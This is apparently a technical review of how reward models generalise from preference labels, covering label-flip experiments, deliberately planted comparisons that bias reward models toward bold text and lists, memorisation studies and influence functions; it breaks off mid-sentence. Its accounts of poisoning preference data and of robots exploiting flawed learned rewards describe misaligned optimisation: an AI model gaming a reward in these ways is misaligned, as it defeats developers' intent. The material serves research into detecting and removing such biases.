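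The explicit model can do better. Its head converges in direction to the maximum-margin separator, the smallest-norm weights that give every training comparison a margin of at least 1. After enough steps, the model correctly ranks every new pair that this separator ranks correctly. The number of such pairs depends entirely on the representations. If they place "sure" near "no", the explicit model will rank "sure" incorrectly.

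The theorem concerns new responses. *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* proves under similar conditions that implicit models can generalise to new prompts, but it uses the same responses in training and testing.

### Paraphrase, translation and new subjects

Razin and colleagues first tested the prediction with prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They then trained four small language models to prefer agreement, this time training all the parameters. The explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly, on both the training prompts and new ones. On paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models were 100% accurate, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time.

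An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so training must have pushed the paraphrases in the wrong direction. The wording may have contributed, because the new phrases for agreement start with "My response would be" and two of the four rejected responses in training also started with "My". An implicit model that has learned to lower the probability of an opening "My" would penalise the new phrases. The update formula predicts this reliance on individual tokens.

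The larger experiment used six language models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with one to eight billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained each on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat, and tested it on 200 others. They also had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French and Spanish, and added test sets on mathematics and code.

| Test set, after training on general chat | Explicit | Implicit |
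|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

Explicit models were more accurate in every version of the chat test. But paraphrasing lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount for both types, 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones, and translation into French lowered it more for the explicit models. The table therefore doesn't show that explicit models lose less accuracy when the wording changes. Razin and colleagues argue that the ordinary test set already contains new wordings of familiar kinds of answer, which would explain why the implicit models are already much less accurate on it.

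Training on mathematics gave a clearer result. After 1,000 training comparisons from RewardMATH, both types of model reached 97% accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same dataset. On the mathematics section of RewardBench, where the content is similar but the form differs, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. On code, the implicit models were ahead again, 74.0% to 60.4%. The theory explains the gap on mathematics but not why implicit models often do better on a new subject, which Razin and colleagues leave open.

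They also tested other explanations for the gap. They proved that an implicit model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, contrary to the popular idea that the gap arises because it must learn this harder task. To separate correct from incorrect answers by a margin of δ, it needs to raise the total probability of correct answers by at most a factor of e^(δ/β), which can leave that probability tiny. In an experiment on finding a route through a graph that visits each point once and returns to the start, implicit models recognised valid routes with 99.3% accuracy but didn't produce any. The gap remained when the researchers removed the reference probabilities or let the explicit model use the representations of all the tokens in a response. A third type of reward model, which scores an answer by the language model's probability of replying "Yes" when asked whether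 the answer is correct, behaved much like the explicit models.

### Where a mistaken label would go

Razin and colleagues did not study mistaken labels, but their formulas apply whichever response the label favours. A mistaken label therefore probably affects the scores of paraphrases more in an explicit model than in an implicit one. If an annotator wrongly prefers the padded answer about exercise, the explicit model should also raise the scores of padded answers that are worded differently, because their feature vectors are similar. The implicit model should mainly raise the scores of answers that share tokens with the padded one.

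In the example with one-word answers, reversing the label so that "no" wins reverses all the changes. "Yes" drops by 0.8, "no" gains 1.2, and "sure" gains 0.2. The implicit model would lower the reward for the correct answer when it is worded as "yes" and slightly raise it when it is worded as "sure". An explicit model would probably lower both.

The implicit and explicit reward models in the chat experiment both fitted more than 99% of their training labels, so they must have fitted most of any mistaken labels too. Any difference between them would be in where those mistakes spread. The inference is weaker for new subjects, because implicit models often generalized to mathematics and code better than explicit ones did, and they might also generalize more from wrong labels. Researchers could test it directly by flipping a few labels and measuring how the scores of paraphrases change.

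### Finding the feature that determines reward

Razin and colleagues' theory holds the representations fixed, but Higuchi and colleagues analyse a two-layer reward model that must learn the relevant feature during training. The input x is a list of d random numbers that stands for a prompt and response. The true reward depends on only one weighted sum of these numbers, ⟨θ*, x⟩, where θ* is a hidden direction. The labels are noisy scores, so the results apply to comparisons only by analogy.

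Each neuron in the first layer starts with a random direction, which is nearly perpendicular to θ* when d is large. Training weights an example with label y by e^(y/T₁), where T₁ is a temperature, so examples with high scores count for more. Higuchi and colleagues prove that if T₁ is above a threshold that does not grow with d, a constant fraction of the neurons turn towards θ*. Apart from logarithmic factors, partly aligning them takes on the order of d^(p−1) examples, or d if that is larger, where p depends on the shape of the reward function. Bringing the alignment to within ε of perfect takes on the order of d/ε² examples. If the temperature is too low, training concentrates on a few misleading examples with high scores before the neurons have turned towards θ*.

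This first stage changes which inputs share an error. At the start, each neuron responds to its own random mixture of the d numbers, so two inputs have similar features only if they agree in many ways. Once the neurons line up with θ*, any two inputs with the same value of ⟨θ*, x⟩ have nearly the same features, however different they are otherwise, so an error in the score of one also appears in the score of the other.

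In the second stage, the first layer stays fixed and ridge regression fits the weights that combine the neurons into a score. Even if the network has learned the right direction, its score can still misrepresent how the reward changes along that direction.

### Small errors that a policy magnifies

Under a KL penalty, the policy favours a response with score r by the exponential factor described earlier, e^(r/T), where a lower temperature T means a weaker penalty. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the reward model scores one in 10,000 too high by 1. Its average squared error is only 0.0001. At T = 0.2, the overrated responses become 148 times as likely relative to the others and make up 1.5% of what the policy writes. At T = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and they make up 69%.

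Higuchi and colleagues express this danger as a bound. The true reward that the policy loses because of errors in the fitted scores is at most

(2MD/T) × E

M is the largest size of the true reward in the region they consider. E is the root-mean-square error of the fitted scores on the weighted training data, after subtracting any constant offset. D measures how poorly those data cover the responses that the ideal and learned policies favour. Even a small E gives little protection if D is large or T is low.

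To make E small where it matters, training should give more weight to responses that the final policy will favour. These weights can in theory be calculated from the labels, as e^(y/T), but developers are more likely to use an earlier reward model as a proxy for the true reward. If the proxy overrates a narrow group of responses, the weights concentrate on that group and training has little data about other responses. The bound then contains an extra factor that can grow as fast as T^(−m) as the temperature T falls, where m is the number of independent directions that the first layer uses. If there are ten directions, the reward has an ordinary rounded peak and D stays the same, halving the temperature multiplies the approximation part of the bound by 64, compared with about 3.4 for weights based on labels. These are upper limits, so the actual increase in error may be much smaller.

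Weights based on labels favour examples whose labels happen to be too high, so the fitted scores also come out too high. Higuchi and colleagues assume that the random errors have the same distribution everywhere, which makes this shift a constant that doesn't affect the policy. The shift would vary if some kinds of response had noisier labels. At T = 0.25, errors spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 raise the fitted score by about 0.27, while errors between −0.1 and 0.1 raise it by only 0.01. If people scored lists less consistently than plain answers, the model would overrate lists even if the errors averaged zero for both.

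### What average guarantees leave open

*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* proves a more general result, and it does so for comparisons. The true reward can be any sufficiently smooth function of d inputs, and the model is a fully connected network of a suitable size. The paper bounds the regret, which is the true reward lost by choosing the response with the highest fitted score instead of the best one, averaged over prompts. With N comparisons, and apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term, the regret shrinks at least as fast as

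N^( −s / ((d + 2s)(3 − 2α)) )

where s measures the smoothness of the reward and α, between 0 and 1, how clearly people prefer the best response. For d = 10 and s = 2, halving this bound takes about 128 times as many comparisons when preferences are almost always clear, and about two million times as many when they are not. For a feature vector with thousands of entries, the exponent is so close to zero that the bound promises almost nothing, unless the reward is extremely smooth.

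The guarantee also requires a fixed set of possible responses whose comparison graph has a spectral gap above some minimum. Typical preference datasets do not meet this condition.

Even where the guarantee applies, it limits only the average error. An average squared error of 0.0001 could mean an error of 0.01 on every prompt, or an error of 1 on one prompt in 10,000 and none on the rest. The bound accounts for the mistaken labels that the Bradley–Terry model predicts, and it holds with high probability over the random draw of those mistakes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any particular comparison. Flipping one of N labels changes the average training loss by an amount on the order of 1/N, yet it can change the scores of every response that shares a rarely tested feature.

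Models with the same average error can also err on different inputs. In the paper's simulations, with ten inputs and 16,384 training comparisons, regret first fell and then rose as the networks grew, and networks with a wide range of widths and depths came close to the minimum. Those networks may have different tangent kernels, so one mistaken label could spread differently in each. Such differences can be large. In Razin and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the explicit and implicit models both had 97% accuracy on held-out comparisons from their own dataset, but their accuracy differed by 47 percentage points on another dataset.

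## What happens when labels are corrupted on purpose

Researchers can learn little from held-out accuracy about where a reward model's mistakes have spread. They can learn more by reversing or adding labels in a known pattern, training a reward model on the result, and comparing it with one trained on the original data. The experiments below corrupt hundreds or thousands of labels at once and measure the combined effect, rather than tracing a single flipped label to its neighbours.

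### Random flips

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, randomly swapped labels in HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset with 160,800 training comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. Wu trained two kinds of reward model on it, one built on DeBERTa, a text encoder with 86 million parameters, and one on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with two billion. Each training run made one pass through the data, with 0, 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the labels swapped. Wu repeated every run with three to five random seeds and did not swap any labels in the 8,552 held-out comparisons.

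Swapping 10% of the labels, or about 16,000, lowered the DeBERTa model's accuracy by 0.9 points. The loss was 2.5 points at 20%, 4.5 at 30% and 17.4 at 50%, where the labels contain no information and the model does no better than chance. Although the loss at 10% was small, that model ordered 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. About 6% of the pairs must therefore have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would occur between any two training runs.

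The average margin shrank much faster. Wu fitted a curve to the decline and estimated that swapping 16.3% of the labels halves the margin for DeBERTa, and 32.6% for Gemma. By the earlier calculation for random flips, small margins should halve at 25% and a margin of 3 at about 15%. Only DeBERTa's figure lies in that range. A single pass through the data may not reach the best fit. Wu also tested nothing between 30% and 50%, so Gemma's figure depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Wu suggests that larger models may resist noise better, but two models are too few to tell.

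Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four public datasets. They trained reward models from four language models and measured how much of its best held-out accuracy each one kept.

| Language model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
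| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues describe performance as unaffected until 30–40% of labels are wrong. That is generous, since random guessing already scores 50%. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 95% of it means 66.5%, but keeping 78.9% means about 55%, which is a quarter of the original advantage over guessing. Model size doesn't explain the differences between models, because on HH-RLHF the plain 7-billion-parameter model lost the most and its chat version, which is the same size, lost the least. Meta had already trained the chat version with RLHF, partly on that same dataset, so a model's earlier training probably matters.

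As the theory of random flips predicts, the noise mostly made these reward models less confident, moving their predicted probabilities towards one half. On UltraFeedback this even improved calibration. The average gap between a model's predicted probability and the observed frequency fell from 0.183 to 0.086.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* tests the effect of corrupting graded labels. It trains a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2, where annotators rate each preference on seven levels from −3 to +3, and replaces some labels with a level drawn at random. Three of the levels favour the right response, one is a tie and three favour the wrong response, so only 43% of the replacements reverse a preference.

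| Labels replaced | Preferences reversed (approx.) | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The paper says that performance with 25% of labels replaced matches the clean baseline. This is true on RM-Bench, but the RewardBench score fell by 3.9 points, which may be partly chance. In a milder test, the researchers moved labels up or down by one level, which can turn a slight preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Those runs scored between 80.8% and 84.6%, and the highest score came from the run in which every label was moved.

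### Length and best-of-N selection

Random swaps also changed which features the scores depended on. In Wu's clean model, the correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16. It rose to 0.22 with 10% of labels swapped and 0.29 with 30%. At 50% it fell to 0.15, although the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, was 0.39. Wu's main text mixes the two measures by comparing 0.16 with 0.39. The rise up to 30% is better evidence because it uses a single measure. It fits the spectral explanation if length is among the first features models learn, because noise would then weaken the subtler features more.

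The preference for length when 50% of labels are swapped is harder to explain. These labels favour neither long nor short answers, so training should raise the weight on length in some runs and lower it in others. If the preference is the same in every run, it must come from something other than the labels, most likely the pretrained network.

Wu then tested whether corrupted reward models select worse responses. For each of 200 prompts, a language model generated 64 responses. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest among the first one, two, four and so on up to all 64 (best-of-N selection), and the clean reward model then scored the selected responses. When the clean model also made the selections, the score rose by 0.335 over a random response. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was close to zero at 50%.

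Each corrupted model's own score for its pick kept rising with N, which Wu calls an illusion of optimisation. Any scoring rule would produce that rise, because the highest of 64 scores cannot be lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer who watches only this score would get no warning. The final judge, a clean model, also learned from HH-RLHF, so the test measures how far the picks depart from what that model scores highly. It would miss any error that the clean and corrupted models both learned from the dataset.

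### Swapping close calls and clear cases

Real mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly across comparisons. In the same study, 50 people chose between pairs of responses and then had to justify some of their choices. In 200 cases, Wu showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they objected in only 9%. Fifteen language models acting as judges took a similar test, and they accepted a false account of their choice more readily when their original preference had been weak. If people behave the same way, mistakes should be concentrated in comparisons where the preference is weak.

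Wu therefore also swapped the labels of the 30% of pairs with the lowest margins and, separately, the 30% with the highest. Swapping the low-margin pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both architectures, while swapping the high-margin pairs left it largely intact. In the DeBERTa model, the low-margin swap changed the order of 40% of the test pairs, almost as many as randomly swapping half the labels did (44%). The high-margin swap changed 23%, close to the 20% changed by randomly swapping 30% of the labels.

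A simple reading of the theory predicts the opposite, that swapping the labels on the clearest cases should do by far the most damage. Suppose ten correctly labelled comparisons test one quality feature, with feature differences of 1 to 10. At the start of training, each comparison pushes the model towards quality in proportion to its feature difference, so the total push is proportional to 55. Swapping a label reverses its push, which subtracts twice the difference from the total. Swapping the three largest therefore subtracts 2 × 27 and leaves 1, while swapping the three smallest subtracts 2 × 6 and leaves 43.

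Much depends on what "margin" means here, but Wu doesn't specify which model supplied the margins or whether they could be negative. A signed margin is negative where the model disagrees with the label, while an absolute margin measures only how far apart the scores are. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, provide a way to test both readings. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, with the data in different orders, and averaged each comparison's signed margin across the models. About a quarter of the averages were negative. They then sorted the comparisons by this average into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group.

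Models trained on the two lowest-margin groups did worse than chance on validation data, and reversing those groups' labels before training improved the results. Models trained on the next two groups, with margins near zero, did about as well as chance. Models trained on the other six learned a good deal. Labels from GPT-4 supported this pattern. On validation data, they agreed with the original labels for 16% of the 500 lowest-margin pairs, 54% of pairs with margins near zero and 96% of the 500 highest-margin pairs.

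Neither signed nor absolute margins would explain a near-total loss of signal. If Wu used signed margins, swapping the labels of the lowest 30% should mostly have corrected bad labels and helped the model. If Wu used absolute margins, the swap should mostly have affected comparisons that contribute almost nothing to training, so little should have changed.

Wu's explanation is that close calls dominate what a reward model learns. That is true of correct labels, but a mistaken label changes the model most where it was confidently right. The split between helpful and harmless data in HH-RLHF may also matter. If most close calls came from one half, swapping their labels could reverse a rule for that whole kind of question. But the changes would then stay mostly within that half, and 40% of all test pairs is a lot to come from one half.

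Wu's results would agree with those of Wang and colleagues if the ranking had been reversed, with the clearest correct labels at the low end. Wu's paper doesn't indicate a reversal, but it describes the method too briefly to rule one out. Publishing each pair's margin would settle the question. Until then, the result is weak evidence that mistakes in close calls are especially harmful.

### Planted preferences for lists and bold text

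In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) planted a preference for a particular feature, which random and targeted swaps are not designed to do. They began with 71,600 comparisons from UltraFeedback, keeping only pairs whose quality ratings differed by more than one point, and deleted every example that contained the format under study. They then added a small number of comparisons between a formatted response and a copy of it without the formatting, always labelling the formatted version as better.

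The two responses have the same content, so strictly speaking the label isn't mistaken but breaks a tie, always in the same direction. The earlier example with two features also had comparisons in which only formatting differed. Deleting the formatted responses also left no other comparisons to test the formatting feature, and the theory predicts that a few labels can then change its weight a lot.

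Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model from Llama-3-8B on each mixture, then tested it on 200 other pairs per format, built in the same way. The table gives the share of pairs in which the formatted response scored higher, counting ties as half. For a model with no preference, the share should be about 50%.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Bold text wins | Lists win |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
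| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

The 0.7% dose adds at most about 500 pairs. The preference for lists jumped at the smallest dose, around 100 pairs, and then levelled off. This is roughly what the logistic loss should produce, since each further label has less effect once the model already predicts it. The preference for bold text rose slowly at first, then jumped sharply between 0.35% and 0.7%. With 200 test pairs, the sampling error is about three points, too small to explain that jump but large enough to make the last few steps for lists uninterpretable. Training runs also vary, and the table doesn't show by how much.

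When Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train language models on responses these reward models had ranked, the preference carried over, and the language models wrote more bold text and lists. Online methods, which generate and score new responses during training, amplified the formats further. After one round with 20,000 prompts, online DPO reached about the same level of bias as one offline run with 60,000, and the bias kept rising in later rounds. Training with the reward model that had no planted pairs also made the formats more common, so the added labels didn't cause the whole effect.

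### Attempts to remove the preference

Deleting the formatted responses can reduce the bias, but it can also make the reward model less accurate. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues left these responses in the UltraFeedback data, and the resulting reward model preferred bold text in 89% of test pairs and lists in 92.5%. Deleting every pair with either format lowered those figures to 49% and 52.5%. It also removed 57% of the data, and accuracy on RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4% on difficult chat questions and from 83.1% to 75.5% on safety.

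Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to the smaller dataset. That may not fully explain it, since Shen and colleagues found that more comparisons often fail to improve RewardBench scores. Another possible explanation is that good answers to some questions are naturally lists, so deleting lists may remove a kind of quality along with the format. Deleting a random 57% of the pairs instead would show which explanation is right.

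Fine-tuning against one bias can also strengthen another. Zhang and colleagues tested FsfairX, an openly available reward model, and OffsetBias, a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned to remove several biases. OffsetBias had a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX (77.5% versus 95.5%) but a stronger preference for lists (84% versus 68.5%).

Zhang and colleagues' remedy gives the reward model two heads, one for quality and one for format. Training fits the two scores jointly to the labels. A penalty term reduces the quality score's correlation with the number of list items or bold words and increases the format score's correlation with them. Bold text is so rare that many training batches contain none, which made the penalty unstable until the researchers grouped the formatted pairs together. The final version scored the response with bold text higher in 50.5% of test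 pairs and the response with a list higher in 53%. Its RewardBench scores were close to or better than those of the untreated model.

A correlation penalty catches only linear relationships. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, December 2025) proposed a broader penalty and tested it in the same set-up, with 0.7% planted pairs for bold text and 1.4% for lists. A small classifier takes the difference between two responses' hidden representations and predicts which response has the unwanted feature. The penalty on the reward model grows with the classifier's accuracy. This changes the features themselves, so they carry less information about formatting for the planted labels to reinforce.

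| | Untreated | Formatted pairs deleted | Two heads | Classifier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text wins | 89.0% | 49.0% | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Lists win | 92.5% | 52.5% | 53.0% | 52.0% |
| RewardBench, chat | 98.3% | 92.2% | 97.2% | 93.0% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 71.4% | 64.4% | 72.8% | 80.1% |
| RewardBench, safety | 83.1% | 75.5% | 82.9% | 89.6% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 92.2% |

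Both treatments remove the preference almost completely, but they require a developer to name the unwanted feature in advance. The higher RewardBench scores in the last column may be partly due to a newer base model rather than the new method. The first three columns match the figures that Zhang and colleagues published for models built on Llama-3-8B, while Li and colleagues used the newer Llama-3.1-8B.

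### A phrase that sometimes predicts the label

Li and colleagues also varied the amount of contamination separately from its direction. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one response in 20%, 40% or 80% of the comparisons in HelpSteer3, a newer relative of HelpSteer2. Depending on the version, the phrase went to the preferred response 70%, 50% or 30% of the time. They left the labels unchanged. To test a standard reward model, they added the phrase to the worse response in each pair and measured how often the model still ranked the better response higher.

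| Comparisons with the phrase | Phrase favours the worse response (30%) | Neither (50%) | Phrase favours the better response (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91.0% | 84.9% | 83.1% |
| 40% | 88.9% | 84.8% | 82.6% |
| 80% | 90.7% | 85.3% | 79.7% |

Putting the phrase into four times as many comparisons did no measurable harm when it was added equally often to preferred and rejected responses (middle column). When it was added mostly to preferred responses, accuracy fell further as the phrase became more common. With the phrase in 80% of comparisons, the classifier penalty raised accuracy from 79.7% to 86.2%.

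Still, 79.7% is a mild failure for a phrase that appeared in four fifths of the data, whereas a few hundred planted pairs produced an 88% preference for bold text. The results differ partly because a model fails the phrase test only if it gives the phrase more weight than the real difference in quality. A 70:30 split by itself justifies a weight of only ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, which any larger quality margin outweighs. In the formatting test, the responses are otherwise identical, so even a tiny weight on bold text determines which one the model prefers. The planted labels also all favored the same formatting, which sets no upper limit on the weight.

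### Earlier experiments with simulated robots

Similar problems had appeared before most reward model research turned to chatbots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks on comparisons between the movements of simulated robots. The true reward came from a known formula, so the researchers could check the learned reward anywhere, including in situations that no comparison had covered.

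A learned reward for a robot that feeds a patient, trained on 52,326 comparisons with no label noise, ranked 97.6% of held-out pairs correctly. The robot trained on it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% when trained on the true reward. Nearly all the training movements approached the mouth from the front. The network had learned to reward a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head. In a simpler task, a robot arm had to reach a target. Its speed happened to correlate slightly with success in the training data, and the arm learned to spin very fast. Removing such distractor features from the network's input greatly improved the arm's performance.

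Tien and colleagues then added noise. One simulated user chose between movements with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it mostly made mistakes when the two movements had similar rewards. In the feeding task with distractor features, they measured each learned reward's distance from the true reward, with zero meaning equivalent.

| | On the training data | On the data that the robot reached by reinforcement learning |
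|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Reward learned from correct labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |

The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the truth on the training data but further from it on the data the robot reached. Choosing a reward by its accuracy on familiar data would therefore have meant choosing the worse one. These results are averages over three runs in one task, and the pattern didn't always hold. In the reaching task, noise increased the gap between the training data and the data the robot reached with a medium-sized dataset, but not with a large one.

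Leftover random error can therefore matter when reinforcement learning moves far in a direction that few comparisons test, as happened with the spinning arm's speed.

### Why 10% and 0.7% cannot be compared directly

These experiments can't tell us how many times more powerful systematic errors are than random ones, because they measured different outcomes.Swapping 10% of labels at random lowered the accuracy of Wu's model by 0.9 points, while planted pairs making up 0.7% of the data moved the preference for lists by 26.5 points.

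A preference for bold text would barely change a reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons. In every category of RewardBench, fewer than 2% of the pairs have bold text in only one response. A reward model that always chose bold text would lose at most about 1.5 points there, not much more than Wu's model lost from 16,000 random swaps. None of these experiments used pairs that differ only in format to test models trained on randomly swapped labels. Such models might do badly on those pairs, because random swaps leave a small accidental weight on every feature, which is enough to decide a pair when only the format differs. One training run might produce a model that prefers lists 80% of the time and another a model that prefers them 20% of the time, though neither would be likely to rank a bad list above a good paragraph.

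The two studies also corrupted their data differently. Wu replaced correct labels with wrong ones in data that already contained mistakes. If 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were wrong to begin with, swapping a random 10% raises the total only to 22%. Zhang and colleagues added new comparisons to data that didn't contain the format, so no existing comparisons contradicted them. In ordinary data, formatted answers win some comparisons and lose others, so the same 500 pairs should have less effect.

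A bias in the pretrained model could account for part of the results. Zhang and colleagues' reward model preferred bold text 57.5% of the time before they planted any biased pairs, and the chat model they built it on already wrote a lot of bold text and lists. The evidence for a bias toward bold text is weak, though. With 200 test pairs, 57.5% is only about two standard errors from an even split, and deleting the formatted pairs in their later experiment gave 49%. A pretrained bias also cannot explain why the preference grew as they planted more pairs, because every reward model in the series started from the same network. It could explain why so few pairs were enough. If the network already represents "well formatted" as a single feature close to "good answer", training only has to increase that feature's weight.

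A fairer comparison would use the same dataset and number of wrong labels. Researchers could flip 500 labels at random in one copy of the dataset and 500 in another only where a plain answer had beaten a list. They would train several models on each copy and report accuracy on ordinary pairs and the average signed margin between formatted and plain versions of the same answer. Random flips should give margins that scatter around the clean model's value, while the targeted flips should shift all the margins towards lists. Repeating the test from a pretrained model that rarely writes lists would show how much of the shift depends on features the network already had.

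## What errors on held-out responses reveal about the training comparisons

In ordinary preference data, nobody has marked which comparisons are mistaken. A developer sees only the result, such as a reward model that scores a padded answer about mortgages above a better short one, and has to trace it back to the comparisons that caused it. To do this, researchers have tried training models with and without particular comparisons, estimating the effect of such retraining without doing it, and testing models on answers that differ in a single feature.

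### Training with and without a comparison

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the same dataset. Each comparison was in the training data of 20 models and held out from the other five. For every comparison they calculated its counterfactual memorisation:

CM = (average probability of the recorded label when trained on it) − (average probability when held out)

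If the 20 models trained on a comparison give its recorded label an average probability of 0.9 and the other five give it 0.3, the label's counterfactual memorisation is 0.6. The 20 models rank that pair as recorded only because they trained on it. A value near zero usually means that the other comparisons already predict the label.

They did this for two datasets. PRISM has 57,900 comparisons from about 1,400 people in 38 countries, who rated answers from 21 chatbots. Community, of which they used the English part, has 137,000 comparisons between answers from a single language model. The reward models, built on Llama-3.2-1B, were trained for three passes through the data, although held-out accuracy peaked after one. The extra passes let them memorise the training data, and lowered held-out accuracy from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community.

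To find out what the memorised comparisons had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described each response by 84 features, such as length, politeness and whether it refused the request. They also included the datasets' information about the people and the chatbots. They then used a small neural network to predict the memorisation figures from the differences between the two responses in each comparison. The table gives R², the share of the variation between comparisons that these predictions explain.

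| Predicted quantity | PRISM | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label when trained on it | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the label when held out | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Counterfactual memorisation | 0.39 | 0.33 |

A small set of features therefore accounts for much of what these reward models get right and wrong, though well over half of the variation in memorisation remains unexplained.

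### Memorised exceptions

In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which chatbot had written each response. Nobody gave the reward models this information, so they must have picked it up from each chatbot's style. They learned to favour the chatbots that people usually preferred. When an unpopular chatbot's answer won, the models trained on that comparison did moderately worse than usual, and the models that had not seen it did far worse.

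In PRISM, length and complexity contributed more than twice as much to the predictions for held-out comparisons as for training comparisons (0.36 against 0.15 on the regression's scale). The models usually got a pair right without having seen it if the longer response had won, but had to memorise it if the shorter one had. The most memorised comparisons in PRISM often had very brief winning responses, sometimes a single word. The models also ranked pairs correctly without having seen them when people preferred the compliant answer, but had to memorise the pairs where people preferred a refusal.

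This fits the earlier kernel calculations, with "longer is better" as a shared feature and the exceptions stored in private ones.

However, high memorisation does not show that a label is wrong. A model that has learned to favour long answers has to memorise a comparison that a short answer won, whether or not the annotator was right. Mistakes that fit the model's preference are even harder to find. Suppose an annotator wrongly preferred the padded answer about exercise. Models that never saw this comparison would favour the padded answer anyway, so its counterfactual memorisation would be close to zero, even though mistakes like this one helped to create the preference.

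In Community, memorisation depended partly on who did the labelling. The models did much worse on unseen comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or choice of topics, but nearly all of them had joined during a second round of recruitment. The models had apparently learned something about how the dataset was put together.

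Verhoeven and colleagues also argue that reward models waste capacity memorising easy comparisons, where people strongly preferred one response. The set-up may partly explain this. In PRISM, the training loss included the gap between people's ratings, so it treated strong preferences differently from weak ones. In Community, they estimated the gap from cases where several people judged the same responses, and when those people disagree, no scores can fit all their labels.

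All these findings are associations, as the paper states, because nobody changed a feature to see what would happen. The average over five held-out models is also noisy. If a pair's probability varied between models with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average would have a standard error of about 0.09. Each split removed everything a person had labelled, so the effect of one comparison is mixed with the effects of that person's other comparisons. A smaller version of the experiment with a three-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions, but much larger models remain untested.

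### Estimating the effect without retraining

Training 25 models is expensive, and it would take far more to isolate single comparisons. An influence function estimates the effect of one comparison from a model that has already been trained. Suppose the training loss gives a comparison d slightly more weight. The best-fitting parameters then move in the direction −H⁻¹∇ℓ(d), where ∇ℓ(d) is the gradient of that comparison's loss and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It plays the same role as the curvature in the flip formula for fixed features. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the loss on a separate validation set gives the influence score that Min and colleagues use:

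I(d) = −∇L_valᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d)

A positive score means giving the comparison more weight would raise the validation loss, so the comparison is harmful, while a negative score means the comparison helps.

The earlier example with 100 comparisons shows what determines the sign of an influence score. The curvature for formatting, including the penalty, was 2. A comparison in which a list beat an equally good plain answer pushes the formatting weight up with a strength of 0.5, so one more copy of it would raise that weight by about 0.5/2 = 0.25. Suppose the validation set has a single pair, a good plain answer against a worse list, and the model gives the plain answer a 60% chance of winning. Each unit of formatting weight raises the loss on this pair by 0.4, so the influence score is 0.25 × 0.4 = +0.1, and the training comparison counts as harmful. If the list were the better answer in the validation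 pair, the score would be −0.1 and the same comparison would count as helpful.

Influence scores also shrink once a model has fitted a label. The gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the recorded label. Under the same approximation, removing a comparison with p = 0.9 has only a tenth of the effect of flipping it. A mislabelled comparison that the model has fully memorised can therefore have a score close to zero, even if correcting the label would improve the model.

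The hard part is H⁻¹. Min and colleagues trained only small matrices added to Llama-3-8B, but these still held 42 million parameters, so H would have about 1.8 quadrillion entries. They used an approximation called DataInf:

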